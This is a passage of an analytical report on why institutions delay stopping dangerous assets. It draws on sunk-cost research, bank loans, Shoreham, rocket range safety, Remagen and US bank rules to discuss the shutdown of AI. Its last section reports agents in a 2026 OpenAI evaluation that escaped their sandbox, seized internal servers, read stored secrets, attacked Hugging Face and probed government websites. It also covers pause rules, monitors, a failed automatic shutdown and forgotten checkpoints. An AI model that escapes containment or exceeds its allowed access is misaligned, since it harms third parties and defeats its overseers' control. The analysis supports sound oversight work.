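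*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combined more than 35 years of research on escalation to compare the many explanations for it, of which sunk cost is only one. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) gives the clearest figures for the size of the sunk-cost effect. It combined about a hundred results and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations in decisions about whether to continue a project. This means a typical person who has already spent money is keener to continue than about 67% of people who have not.

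That is a moderate effect, and it varied widely between studies. Most used invented scenarios, and only three of the samples for project decisions were of non-students who knew some economics. Training in economics did not reliably protect people from the effect. The effect was also larger when more time had passed between the first investment and the later one, which is worrying for long projects.

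When choices have real consequences, many people ignore sunk costs. Roth and colleagues describe a computer treasure hunt in which most players disregarded what they had paid to reach an island, and a field experiment in Zambia in which the price households paid for a water purifier did not affect how much they used it. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery, then offered them a plainly better one. Most switched, but 23% kept the worse lottery. Attachment to what they already owned accounted for about a third of the effect. Mental effort may matter less than money, since Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) report that direct replications of one sunk cost effect involving mental effort failed.

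The sunk-cost bias therefore seems to be real but far from universal. It could still delay a shutdown if the only person who can order one has it.

### New managers and old loans

One way to check whether any of this applies to executives is to compare bank managers who approved a loan that is now in trouble with their successors, who have no past decision to defend. Both can either admit the loss or lend more in the hope that the borrower recovers.

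*Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. Banks with more turnover among senior managers tended to set aside more money for loan losses afterwards and write off more bad loans. Setting aside money and writing off loans did not predict later turnover, so banks were probably not just firing managers over loans they had already recognised as bad.

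New managers writing off old loans is what we would expect if people struggle to give up on their own decisions. But new managers also have another reason to do it, since they can blame their predecessors for the losses and look better in later years. The change of managers may also coincide with other changes at the bank, which could themselves lead to write-offs.

Tantri (2025), in *The Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending During A Crisis*, deals with the timing by studying Indian state banks, whose chief executives must retire at 60. This rule forced 11 of the 27 banks to change their chief executive during the global financial crisis. After the change, these banks were about 29% less likely than the others to make new loans to firms whose profits had not covered their interest payments even before the crisis, and about 30% less likely to ease the terms of such firms' existing loans.

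Tantri finds two signs that the longer-serving chief executives were wrong to keep lending, even though they knew the borrowers better. Auditors later sent in by the central bank found that banks' provisions for losses fell further short where the old chief executive had stayed. Firms that borrowed from banks with new chief executives also increased their investment more, which suggests that the old ones had been propping up firms with poor prospects.

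The delay was harmful, but sunk-cost bias may not have caused it. An Indian bank chief's next job depends partly on the profits the bank reports while he is in charge. From August 2008, the central bank let banks ease a loan's terms without classifying the loan as bad. An outgoing chief executive could use this rule to hide a loss and hope to retire before the borrower failed, whereas a new one would probably still be there when it happened. In banks that were short of capital, even new chief executives put off admitting losses. They had no past loans of their own to justify, but admitting the losses could have threatened the bank and their careers.

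A newcomer can be biased too. Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri found in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* that new chief executives of Indian banks raised provisions and cut lending. According to Tantri's summary, they did this to protect themselves from the consequences of their predecessors' decisions. A new head of an AI company might likewise be too ready to delete an old model, because he would be in charge during any later disaster but could easily blame any lost revenue on his predecessor.

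A bank's relationships with its customers can also delay a write-off. *Relationship banking and escalating commitments to bad loans* compares small Texas banks from 1994 to 2002 and finds that those in smaller counties stuck with bad loans more, even after allowing for psychological and social causes. Banks in smaller counties have fewer possible customers, which gives them a business reason to keep the ones they have.

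### Shoreham

In 1966 the Long Island Lighting Company announced a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, New York, and estimated its cost at $75 million. Over the next 23 years the cost rose to more than $5 billion. The company then agreed with the state to abandon the plant, which had never entered service. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) examines Shoreham because nearly all earlier research on escalation had studied individuals.

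They found support for a theory in which the reasons for continuing a project change over time. It begins because it looks profitable. When results disappoint, its managers defend their earlier choices. Later the whole organisation and outsiders such as suppliers and politicians depend on the project, so it can continue even after it stops making economic sense. If this is right, replacing one stubborn manager late in the process would not help much.

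The company may have acted rationally at each step, despite the total bill. Suppose it had spent $3 billion and believed that another $500 million would finish a plant worth $1 billion. It should then have finished the plant, whatever it had already spent. If it underestimated the remaining cost every year, it could have made that apparently correct decision again and again. Its mistake would be failing to learn from its own forecasts, much like the AI company that expects an answer every Friday.

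Some of the money spent on Shoreham may not have been sunk, either, because finishing the plant was a way to recover it. American regulators generally let a utility charge customers for a plant that runs, but may not let it recover the full cost of one it abandons. The company gave up the plant only after the state offered it a settlement that included higher electricity prices. Its behavior fits a response to incentives at least as well as it fits the sunk cost fallacy, although both could have played a part.

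The company's construction budget did not account for local people's fears. Officials in the surrounding county concluded that they could not evacuate residents safely after an accident and refused to take part in emergency planning. The company would have lost its plant by stopping, while much of the risk from running it would have fallen on its neighbours.

### When persisting protects a reputation

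Managers who keep investing in failing projects may be acting rationally for their own careers. Umphres (2020), a Harvard dissertation, reports four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults. Participants rated people who put more into a project as more competent, warm and confident if those people had already invested in it, and as less so if they had not. The results also held when real money was at stake. A manager who expects colleagues to think like this has a good reason to continue a project that he privately believes is failing.

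Other experiments suggest the same. In *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, people persisted more when they believed a partner could see their decisions, though the researchers had not predicted this. People also dislike looking wasteful, according to older research by Arkes. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* (Zhu and Feldman, 2025) replicated two of three studies from that research.

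In the earlier example, the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster during the investigation, so the chance of disaster if the manager keeps it running is one in a thousand. If he would lose his job, shares and reputation in a disaster, and these are worth $20 million to him, keeping the model running costs him $20,000 on average. If he pauses it, there is a 90% chance that he has interrupted a profitable product for nothing. If he would lose a bonus for that, he is better off keeping the model running, even though this costs the world $1 billion on average.

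Reputation cannot explain everything, because the students who answered Arkes and Blumer's questionnaires had no careers that depended on a radar-proof plane. But for managers it may matter more than bias does, and the two call for different remedies. A lecture on the sunk-cost fallacy will not help someone who understands it and is protecting himself. The company would have to treat an honest false alarm as part of the job. It could also give the later decision to someone who did not make the first one. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested changing the decision-maker in a working organisation and found that it reduced escalation under some conditions.

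### How to tell them apart in a real case

Memos that mention past spending are unreliable evidence of sunk-cost bias, though they are the most obvious kind. In 1981 two American senators defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project, on the grounds that stopping would waste the $1.1 billion already spent. Arkes and Blumer, who quote them, concede that the senators may have had other motives. Politicians often have constituents who want such projects, for example. A manager who is biased by sunk costs may also never mention them, and talk only about the weakness of the evidence for stopping.

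A better test is whether the owner paused the asset when doing so would have cost little. An owner who refuses to destroy an asset but suspends it during the investigation is following the formula. Keeping it running despite the low cost of a pause needs some other explanation. Estimates of that cost have to allow for the pause lasting longer than planned, since the 737 MAX was grounded for far longer than Boeing had expected its repair to take.

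A cautious owner can also say which test would settle the matter, when the result is due and what result would lead to a shutdown. If the owner asks for another test once the result arrives, or raises the standard of proof after bad news, caution is a poor explanation for the delay. Another check is to show the same evidence to competent people who did not build the asset and will not gain from its sales. If they would stop it and the owner would not, something other than the evidence is causing the delay. As the Indian banks show, that could be career incentives as easily as bias.

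A fair sample for these tests includes good projects that were abandoned too soon as well as bad ones that were kept going. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester separated the two mistakes in experiments with innovation managers and found that the mistakes had different effects on how strongly the managers escalated their commitment next time. A company's response to its second alarm may therefore depend on whether it overreacted or underreacted to the first.

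By this standard, the cases covered so far contain little direct evidence of sunk-cost bias. General Motors had invested very little in its ignition switch, and its delay seems much better explained by partial liability, since drivers bore the danger. In other cases, caution explains some of the delay, but rarely why an institution didn't take a cheap temporary measure. Sunk-cost bias may have mattered more than the documents show, by making warnings look weaker to the people responsible for the asset.

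An AI company could make its own delays easier to judge by writing down, when a warning arrives, its estimates, the date by which it expects an answer, and the finding that would make it stop. This record would show whether the company kept moving its deadline. But the company might still leave most of the possible damage out of its estimates because other people would suffer it, so someone who counts the whole loss would have to do the calculation as well.

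## Does it matter who has the authority to decide?

A company that counts only its own losses can wait too long to stop a dangerous product even if it calculates correctly. One remedy is to let somebody else decide. Institutions have used four arrangements: the owner decides, an officer on the spot acts under a standing order, an outside regulator orders the action, or a rule triggers it automatically. A standing order, like the one the French admirals held at Toulon, tells a subordinate in advance to act when a stated condition is met.

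| Who decides | Time it shortens | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Recognition, because the owner usually sees the evidence first | Acting late when other people bear the damage |
| An officer under a standing order | Decision, because nobody has to ask for permission | Acting on a misreading, or hesitating for fear of punishment |
| An outside regulator | Decision, once the evidence is clear | Acting late on second-hand information, or too harshly because someone else pays |
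| An automatic rule | Decision, sometimes to a fraction of a second | Destroying something harmless on bad data, or acting late because the rule measures the wrong thing |

Knight Capital's managers probably saw their firm's trouble sooner than any regulator could have. But an owner that has the evidence first may still not act on it, as General Motors showed.

A regulator does not lose revenue when a product is withdrawn, but it first has to learn of the problem, often from the company itself. After that, its speed seems to depend on whether it still has to interpret the evidence. Canadian inspectors could order the ostrich cull almost at once because a positive test left little to interpret, whereas the FDA's scientists had to assess each food hazard individually. A government can also act before it has the legal authority, as Denmark's did with its mink.

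### The officer who can destroy a rocket

The officers who protect the public from rocket launches have the best-developed standing order. According to *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch site, their equipment in the 1960s used a radio signal from the ground to cut off fuel to the engines and then set off small charges that split the tanks, so that the propellants would burn up before the rocket hit the ground. NASA ran the Apollo programme, but the Air Force ran range safety and required NASA to submit its flight plans in advance.

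An Air Force officer had the power to destroy the Space Shuttle during launch, even with a crew on board, according to Universe Today's *Shuttle Launch Controllers Prepared to Press "Self Destruct" Button*. After Challenger broke apart in 1986, its two booster rockets kept flying, and the officer destroyed them about 37 seconds later.

The current rules for Cape Canaveral in Florida and Vandenberg in California come from Space Systems Command (2022), a branch of the US Space Force. If a launch relies on a destruct signal from the ground, the mission flight control officer is the "sole decision-making authority" on whether to send it. This officer answers to the commander of the launch range, who is responsible for protecting people and property. The launch customer supplies data about the rocket and can request special rules for a flight, but the range's safety office must approve them.

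The customer has no say during the flight because it has the most to lose from a destruct command, while the people under the flight path are most at risk if the command isn't sent. This separation is incomplete for military launches, because Space Systems Command's programme offices buy launches and its head is the range commander's superior. That may matter little in practice, since there wouldn't be time to refer a decision that far up.

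### Limits set before the launch

Long before the launch, the range's analysts calculate where debris would fall if the rocket failed at each point in its flight. They draw "destruct lines" far enough from the areas they must protect that debris from a rocket destroyed at a line wouldn't reach those areas. During the flight, the officer's screen shows where the rocket would land if its engines stopped then. If reliable tracking data shows this spot crossing a destruct line, the officer may destroy the rocket.

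The rules also let the officer destroy a rocket that has not crossed a line if it is flying so erratically that letting it continue seems too dangerous. If tracking fails, a time limit applies. The analysts work out in advance the shortest time in which a rocket could go from normal flight to threatening a protected area, assuming that it turned in the worst direction. If that time is eight seconds, for example, and no tracking data has come back by then, the officer may destroy the rocket even though it could be flying perfectly.

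Under this rule, missing information counts as a danger, whereas GM's engineers treated it as a reason to keep selling cars. *Human Systems Integration (HSI) for Safety-Critical Range Operations at Wallops Flight Facility* (Null, Daiker and colleagues, 2019) is a NASA study of a launch site in Virginia. Officers there call the time limit "green time", and they told the researchers that a countdown on their screens would help them.

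Null and colleagues write that officers often have only seconds to act. Space Systems Command therefore generally wants tracking data to reach the officer's screen within a quarter of a second, and allows for the remaining delay when it draws the destruct lines. Even so, rockets often explode or break up before the officer can react, according to the National Academies' *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000).

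Officers train on simulated failures and have written rules, but neither guarantees a calm decision. Less than 15 minutes before one launch at Wallops, a patrol boat appeared in the danger area. While an officer calculated the risk by hand, several colleagues crowded round to look at his screens, ask questions and help. He did not report feeling stressed, but the researchers thought the crowd could have affected his accuracy. At Vandenberg, bookcases behind the main consoles keep observers away from the officers.

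Destroying a stray rocket is also easier than destroying a working asset, because a rocket that has left its course is rarely of any further use. The officer gives up little more than a captain who scuttles a trapped ship. We can learn more from the officer's power to stop a countdown, because a rocket on the pad still has its full value. Here the ranges seem to have been too cautious, as can easily happen when officials don't pay for the delays they order. The National Academies found that many of the ranges' detailed guidelines avoided risk instead of managing it. General Stephen Purdy, who commanded the range at Cape Canaveral, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* that it had once been "the range of the 'No'". He added that this was workable when a range launched only four or five rockets a year.

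### Automatic flight termination

The newest rockets carry a computer that can destroy them without a signal from the ground. The safety office turns its rules into a data file, and the computer checks the rocket's position against it during the flight. The Air Force planned to make its two main ranges switch to such systems in 2022, and the Space Force later set a deadline of 2025. People on the ground can only watch, so Space Systems Command lets their screens lag by up to about five seconds.

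The change was mainly to cut costs, rather than because officers were slow. Purdy estimated that a launch with a ground-controlled destruct system needed about 16 range systems, compared with about five for an automatic one. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the switch would also free 13 staff and let the range prepare for its next launch sooner.

Jacob Keller and two colleagues interviewed flight controllers, regulators and engineers about what could go wrong with automatic termination. According to the abstract in Ohio State University's *Journal of Space Safety Engineering Publications*, automatic termination assumes that the system is really autonomous, that the safety analysis covered everything, that the computer will respond properly to whatever happens, and that software can capture an experienced officer's judgement. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the system could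 destroy a sound rocket or create a danger of its own. An officer can at least take a second to think when something happens that the analysts didn't foresee.

### Remagen, March 1945

In the last months of the Second World War, German officers on the Rhine had standing orders that were much harder to follow. They had to keep each bridge open as long as possible for their retreating troops, but destroy it before the Americans could cross.

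In October 1944 an American bomb hit a bridge at Cologne and set off the demolition charges that German engineers had already fitted, destroying the bridge months before Germany needed to lose it. Kamenir, in an article for Warfare History Network, writes that Hitler wanted scapegoats and ordered courts-martial for the officers he held responsible. *A Rhine Bridge at Remagen*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, describes the stricter rules that followed. Engineers could fit charges only when the front was within eight kilometres of a bridge, and could attach the igniters only when demolition seemed unavoidable. The officer with tactical responsibility for the area had to give written orders both to prepare the charges and to fire them.

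At the railway bridge at Remagen, it was unclear until the last day which officer would have the authority to decide. Captain Willi Bratge commanded the town's defence, Captain Karl Friesenhahn commanded the engineers, and the anti-aircraft troops answered to neither. On the night of 6–7 March a general sent his adjutant, Major Hans Scheller, to take over. Scheller lost contact with the vehicle carrying his radio, made a detour to look for petrol and reached the bridge at about 11:15.

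American troops came out of the woods above Remagen shortly before 13:00. Reports of them reached the bridge, but Scheller was reluctant to destroy it. An artillery captain had said his battalion was on its way with its guns, and Scheller did not want to strand it on the wrong side of the river. The Americans fought through the town and approached the bridge at about 16:00. Friesenhahn then acted on his own initiative and blew a crater in the approach to hold up their tanks. As he went to get the order to blow up the bridge itself, a shell knocked him unconscious for 15 minutes.

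Scheller finally agreed. Bratge made everyone wait while a lieutenant wrote down the exact wording and time of the order. When Bratge shouted the order to Friesenhahn, Friesenhahn also asked for it in writing, but gave way because time was short. He turned the firing key three times and nothing happened. A sergeant ran onto the bridge under fire and lit an emergency charge by hand. The explosion lifted the bridge, which then settled back onto its piers. American infantry ran across, and almost 8,000 men followed within 24 hours.

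The order came roughly three hours after the Americans arrived above the town. We cannot attribute all of that delay to fear of punishment, because Scheller had a good military reason to wait, as the troops who had not crossed still needed the bridge. The effect of the Cologne affair is easier to see in the last few minutes, when two officers under fire stopped to make sure they had a record of who had ordered what.

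The delay also made the order harder to carry out. The firing circuit had passed a test shortly beforehand, and most of the Germans involved thought an American shell had cut the cable. If they were right, an order at 13:00 would probably have worked. Even if the circuit had failed then, Friesenhahn could have sent a team to repair it.

Hitler now wanted someone to punish for acting too late. A special tribunal acquitted Friesenhahn but sentenced Scheller, Bratge and three other officers to death. Bratge survived because he was an American prisoner, and firing squads shot the other four. The armed forces announced the sentences in a communiqué reproduced in *Remagen Bridge was abandoned due to negligence and cowardice*. The damaged bridge collapsed ten days after its capture, killing 28 American engineers. The Army's history concludes that Germany might have lost the war just as quickly without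 the crossing.

### How penalties change the decision

A simple calculation shows why the penalty for a false alarm matters. Suppose an officer has to choose now between destroying an asset and leaving it alone. The asset is dangerous with probability p. The officer will suffer a penalty A for destroying a harmless asset and a penalty B for sparing a dangerous one. On average, destroying it costs the officer (1 − p)A and sparing it costs pB, so an officer who thinks only of the penalties will destroy it when

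p > A / (A + B)

If an officer faces equal penalties for a false alarm and a missed danger, the officer acts once danger is more likely than not. If the penalty for a false alarm is nine times as large, the officer waits until danger is 90% likely.

The same formula gives the right threshold for society if A and B are the real losses. Deleting the $10 billion model from the earlier example to prevent a $1 trillion disaster is worthwhile once the disaster is about 1% likely. An employee who would lose his job for either mistake would wait until it was 50% likely. For a pause that costs $0.1 billion, the right threshold is only about 0.01%, assuming the pause would prevent the disaster. For the employee to make the right decision, the company would have to make the penalty for a mistaken pause tiny compared with the penalty for ignoring a real danger.

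Harsh punishments for acting too early and for acting too late do not cancel out in practice, although under the formula they might. Kamenir describes officers on the Rhine who feared both destroying their bridges too early and destroying them too late. People in that position have a strong reason to get someone else's approval first. Managers on the platforms near Piper Alpha did something similar when they waited for word from Aberdeen.

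Abolishing every penalty for false alarms would make officers too quick to stop the system. Under the formula, an officer who faces no penalty for a mistake should stop it at the slightest doubt, which is roughly what Purdy disliked about the old launch range. A company could instead review an officer's false alarms together once a year and look for a pattern. It could also protect anyone who acted on a written condition, whatever the investigation found later. A launch officer can justify destroying a rocket by showing that it crossed a set line. Scheller had no such clear condition, because his orders left him to judge when demolition was "unavoidable".

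### The bank rules of 1991

American bank regulators in the 1980s had the authority to close failing savings banks but often did not use it. They let insolvent ones stay open in the hope that they would recover, and taxpayers eventually paid more than $100 billion. In 1991 Congress therefore passed a law that required regulators to take set steps as a bank's capital fell. Capital is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank sold everything and paid its debts. These were the main thresholds when the financial crisis began in 2008:

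| Category | Total capital, as a share of assets weighted by risk | Core capital, as a share of all assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to raise capital and limit its growth |
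| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulators must impose further measures, such as selling shares or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | No separate test | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Regulators must take over the bank within 90 days |

Regulators can put off a takeover beyond the 90-day limit if they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agree that something else would work better. But they must document their reasons and review the decision every 90 days. Officials must therefore justify waiting, whereas in the 1980s they could simply do nothing.

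The rules did not prevent large losses after 2008. In a 2011 report, the Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) found that every bank that went through this process and then failed cost the insurance fund money. Those losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as losses from banks that failed without going through it. The banking agencies' inspectors general also reviewed the rules that year and concluded that action based on capital tended to come too late.

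The main reason is that capital is a lagging measure. Suppose a bank has $1 billion in assets and $50 million in capital, or 5%. Its property loans have lost $60 million, so it is already insolvent by $10 million. But the loss appears in its accounts only as borrowers miss payments and managers admit the money is gone. The bank reaches the 2% trigger only after recording about $31 million of the loss. Even if regulators closed it immediately, the insurer would still lose money.

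The rule therefore made the decision faster but took effect too late. Regulators often recognised the trouble much earlier. More than 80% of the banks that failed had been on an official watch list, for over a year on average. Regulators could have acted sooner under their other powers, but they did so inconsistently. A fixed threshold may encourage this inconsistency, because an official can treat a bank that has not reached it as someone else's responsibility or as not yet a problem.

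The measure can miss a failure entirely, as it did with Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The bank still counted as well capitalised when depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day, and regulators closed it the next morning. Its accounts showed many of its bonds at their original cost, although rising interest rates had cut their market value. The run took two days, so a 90-day limit did not help.

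The bank rules and automatic flight termination are both triggers, but flight termination relies on much better measurements. A rocket's computer gets fresh position data from its sensors many times a second. Regulators get a bank's capital ratios once a quarter, and these depend on loss estimates made by the bank's own managers, who have an interest in the result. Some Indian bank chiefs used that freedom to hide bad loans until they retired.

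### Choosing an arrangement for AI

Some dangers from AI can be measured well enough for an automatic rule. A company could cut off an agent that spends more than a set amount, starts more copies of itself than its task allows, or contacts a computer outside an approved list. Software can count these things as they happen. A rule based on a model's score in a safety test would be more like the bank rules, because the company would choose the test, run it only occasionally, and have a reason to prefer a good result. The model might also behave better during the test than afterwards.

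An officer acting under a standing order suits cases where someone must judge the evidence but the decision cannot wait for a board meeting. The officer would need the technical means to pause the model and would need to report to a manager who is not responsible for its sales. The decision to delete the model could stay with a slower body, since most of the urgency is gone once the model has been successfully paused. The officer and that body should not receive conflicting orders like those given to the fleet at Novorossiysk.

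In *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, Newman wants an independent body, probably a government one, to hold the authority to shut down an AI. That body would depend on the company for information unless it had its own access to the logs. Newman expects even an independent body to face pressure to leave a widely used system running. He therefore wants to keep any AI that might need shutting down out of critical systems, and to stop the economy from depending too much on one design. Otherwise the officer's pause button would also switch off hospitals and payment systems, so a sensible officer would hesitate to press it.

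The launch ranges' rule about missing data may be the easiest to copy. A company can tell when its monitoring has stopped working, even though it cannot define a boundary that a deceptive model would visibly cross. It could estimate how much harm an agent might do unobserved, set a time limit based on that estimate, and pause the agent if the monitoring has not come back by then. Most of these pauses would be unnecessary, because monitoring software usually fails for ordinary technical reasons. But a paused agent, unlike a destroyed rocket, can resume its work as soon as the monitoring is back.

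## What have AI companies done when their own systems misbehaved?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The next month, OpenAI gave its staff a standing order to pause suspicious agents. The break-in is the best-documented case of an AI company deciding whether to stop a misbehaving system. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives many of the times to the minute. The company had an obvious interest in protecting its image, but its account is easier to believe because much of what it admits is embarrassing.

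### Eight weeks of warnings

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI was training several models purely for research. It tested one of them on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in finding and exploiting security flaws, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the model could do. OpenAI runs such tests in a "sandbox", a computing environment that should have no access to the internet. Some agents could not solve their exercises and left the sandbox to look for answers elsewhere. Thousands of agents got out and hundreds joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

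| Date (2026) | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that OpenAI need not stop it |
| 5 July | Responders investigate a crashed server, find that agents have taken control of it, and shut it down |
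| 7 July | Security evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A new alert reports unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 23 July | OpenAI has locked down the weights of the model family |
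| 29 July | Staff find another checkpoint of the same family still in use and shut it down |

OpenAI had its first warning more than six weeks before the break-in and nearly eight weeks before it stopped the runs. How much of that was recognition time is debatable, as it was with General Motors' stalling cars. The responders on 27 June had already traced the alert to ExploitGym and seen that agents were using an internal server to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue, but they may have thought hacking was normal in a test of hacking.

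If they had stopped it, the stop would have come two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But it would have helped only if it had lasted, and the events of early July suggest it might not have. On 5 July OpenAI took the damaged server offline. Over the next two days it closed the flaw the agents had used and rebuilt the server. It then restarted the evaluations, although nobody had worked out why the agents had attacked the server. Minutes after midnight on 8 July, agents were back on the internet. The leaders handling that incident did not know about the agents' message board, or did not see why it mattered, even though others at the company had noticed it in May and again in June.

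The staff seem to have treated a misbehaving model as a broken server, much as GM's engineers treated a safety defect as a nuisance. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incident. Neither money nor sunk costs explain much of what happened. The research model had no customers, and keeping one evaluation switched off for a few weeks would have cost a company of OpenAI's size almost nothing, so pausing was clearly the better choice under the earlier calculation about waiting.

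Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. We don't know how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had investigated that spring and rightly dismissed. OpenAI's own accounts of the warnings differ slightly. In its technical report, the company wrote that some early signals "could have" prompted an earlier response, but in a post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have".

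### Stopping the model

On 19 July OpenAI stopped the first runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after an alert about odd use of internal accounts. During that time the agents gained control of a group of OpenAI's research computers and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Responders had to trace the alert to the evaluation before they knew what to stop. Nothing suggests that anyone hesitated because of the losses a shutdown would cause. The responders had not yet linked OpenAI's agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

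Stopping every copy then took another ten days, much longer than one would expect with software. Staff had reported by 23 July that all work using the model family had ended, but OpenAI dates the end of all training and use of the main model to 25 July and doesn't explain the difference. On 29 July it found one more checkpoint, a version saved during training. The checkpoint was handling little traffic, but a single forgotten copy would be enough for a model that was trying to spread. Newman had predicted in 2023 that companies would have versions nobody had catalogued. Executing a shutdown may therefore be slower for AI than the ease of stopping any one program suggests.

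OpenAI destroyed nothing. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

The second model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, and OpenAI was still selling it in late August. OpenAI's reason is that customers use a version with protections the test version lacked. It later found that putting the model in its normal ChatGPT setting made attempts to compromise other systems more than 100 times rarer. That is a good reason, and the research model did most of the damage. But the research model, which OpenAI locked away, had no customers, so the incident is weak evidence about whether the company would give up a valuable product.

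### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's main remedy was to monitor its models' written reasoning and actions more widely. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page safety, security and research staff, who should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Almost an hour could therefore pass before the activity is paused, even if everyone followed the rule. The monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

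The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep going, as the Drell panel wanted for nuclear weapons. On 27 June, it would have required a pause if the alert had counted as severe, because responders had already confirmed that the alert was real. On 19 July, it would have stopped the run by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets, but only if staff had identified the right run by then.

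OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the monitors would have worked, because researchers used lessons from the incident to improve detection of this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. In August OpenAI promised clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, but did not say who those people would be.

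The new system had an early test on 20 September, when a research model in training contacted a public chatbot on the internet while working on a search task. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

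The time taken to recognize the problem had fallen from weeks to 18 minutes. The delay afterwards is harder to judge, but if this alert belonged to the most severe class, staff overran their limit by about two hours. They may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked, in which case having a kill switch made them slower to stop the run themselves. Friesenhahn found at Remagen that turning the firing key had done nothing, and an operator likewise needs to check that a system has actually stopped.

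OpenAI took much longer to notice some incidents, or at least the people affected learned of them much later. In June an agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website for health insurance statistics, and the Australian authorities learned of it only in September. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may also have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

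### Two training pauses

OpenAI's first training pause began in late July and lasted two weeks. The company disclosed it only on 18 August, after it had ended, so news reports place it in either July or August.

| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Two weeks from late July | Announced 25 September; OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models |
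| Exceptions and extensions | Smaller-scale work continued or soon resumed; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | The model that escaped never resumed training |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) correctly described the first pause as covering only some aspects of training. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI had also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, but it restored restricted access fairly quickly. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company was still holding back some smaller experiments.

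Part of the summer's delay had a different cause. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, its next major model, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. The company's safety rules, first published in 2023, required it to slow development until it had stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models over such a danger. Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI was responding to the model's capability before any harm had occurred.

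This is a promising but mild example of a condition set in advance. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI announced that Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, but that its safeguards were good enough for release anyway. OpenAI had written the threshold, run most of the tests and judged the safeguards itself. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of its attempts at very hard exercises, while Astra never tried. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had designed the test around an incident it already knew about.

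The second pause was broader and about twice as long, although the September escape did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI promised not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had further tested its defences by attacking them. It announced the restart in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, after using its strongest models to look for ways out and finding several. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the new training environment has no internet access.

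OpenAI also abandoned the model that had escaped, writing off work it had already paid for, and planned to train a new one with better alignment, either from an earlier point or from scratch. TechSpot reports only that the model will not resume training, so OpenAI may well have kept the weights.

The company may have become more cautious because its first repairs had failed, but it was also under much more pressure. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) notes that the second pause came five days after the escape, but only hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. As with the Air Force's SRAM-A missile, we can't separate the effect of publicity from that of better evidence. OpenAI told Condon's agency that it expected to "hit pause" again.

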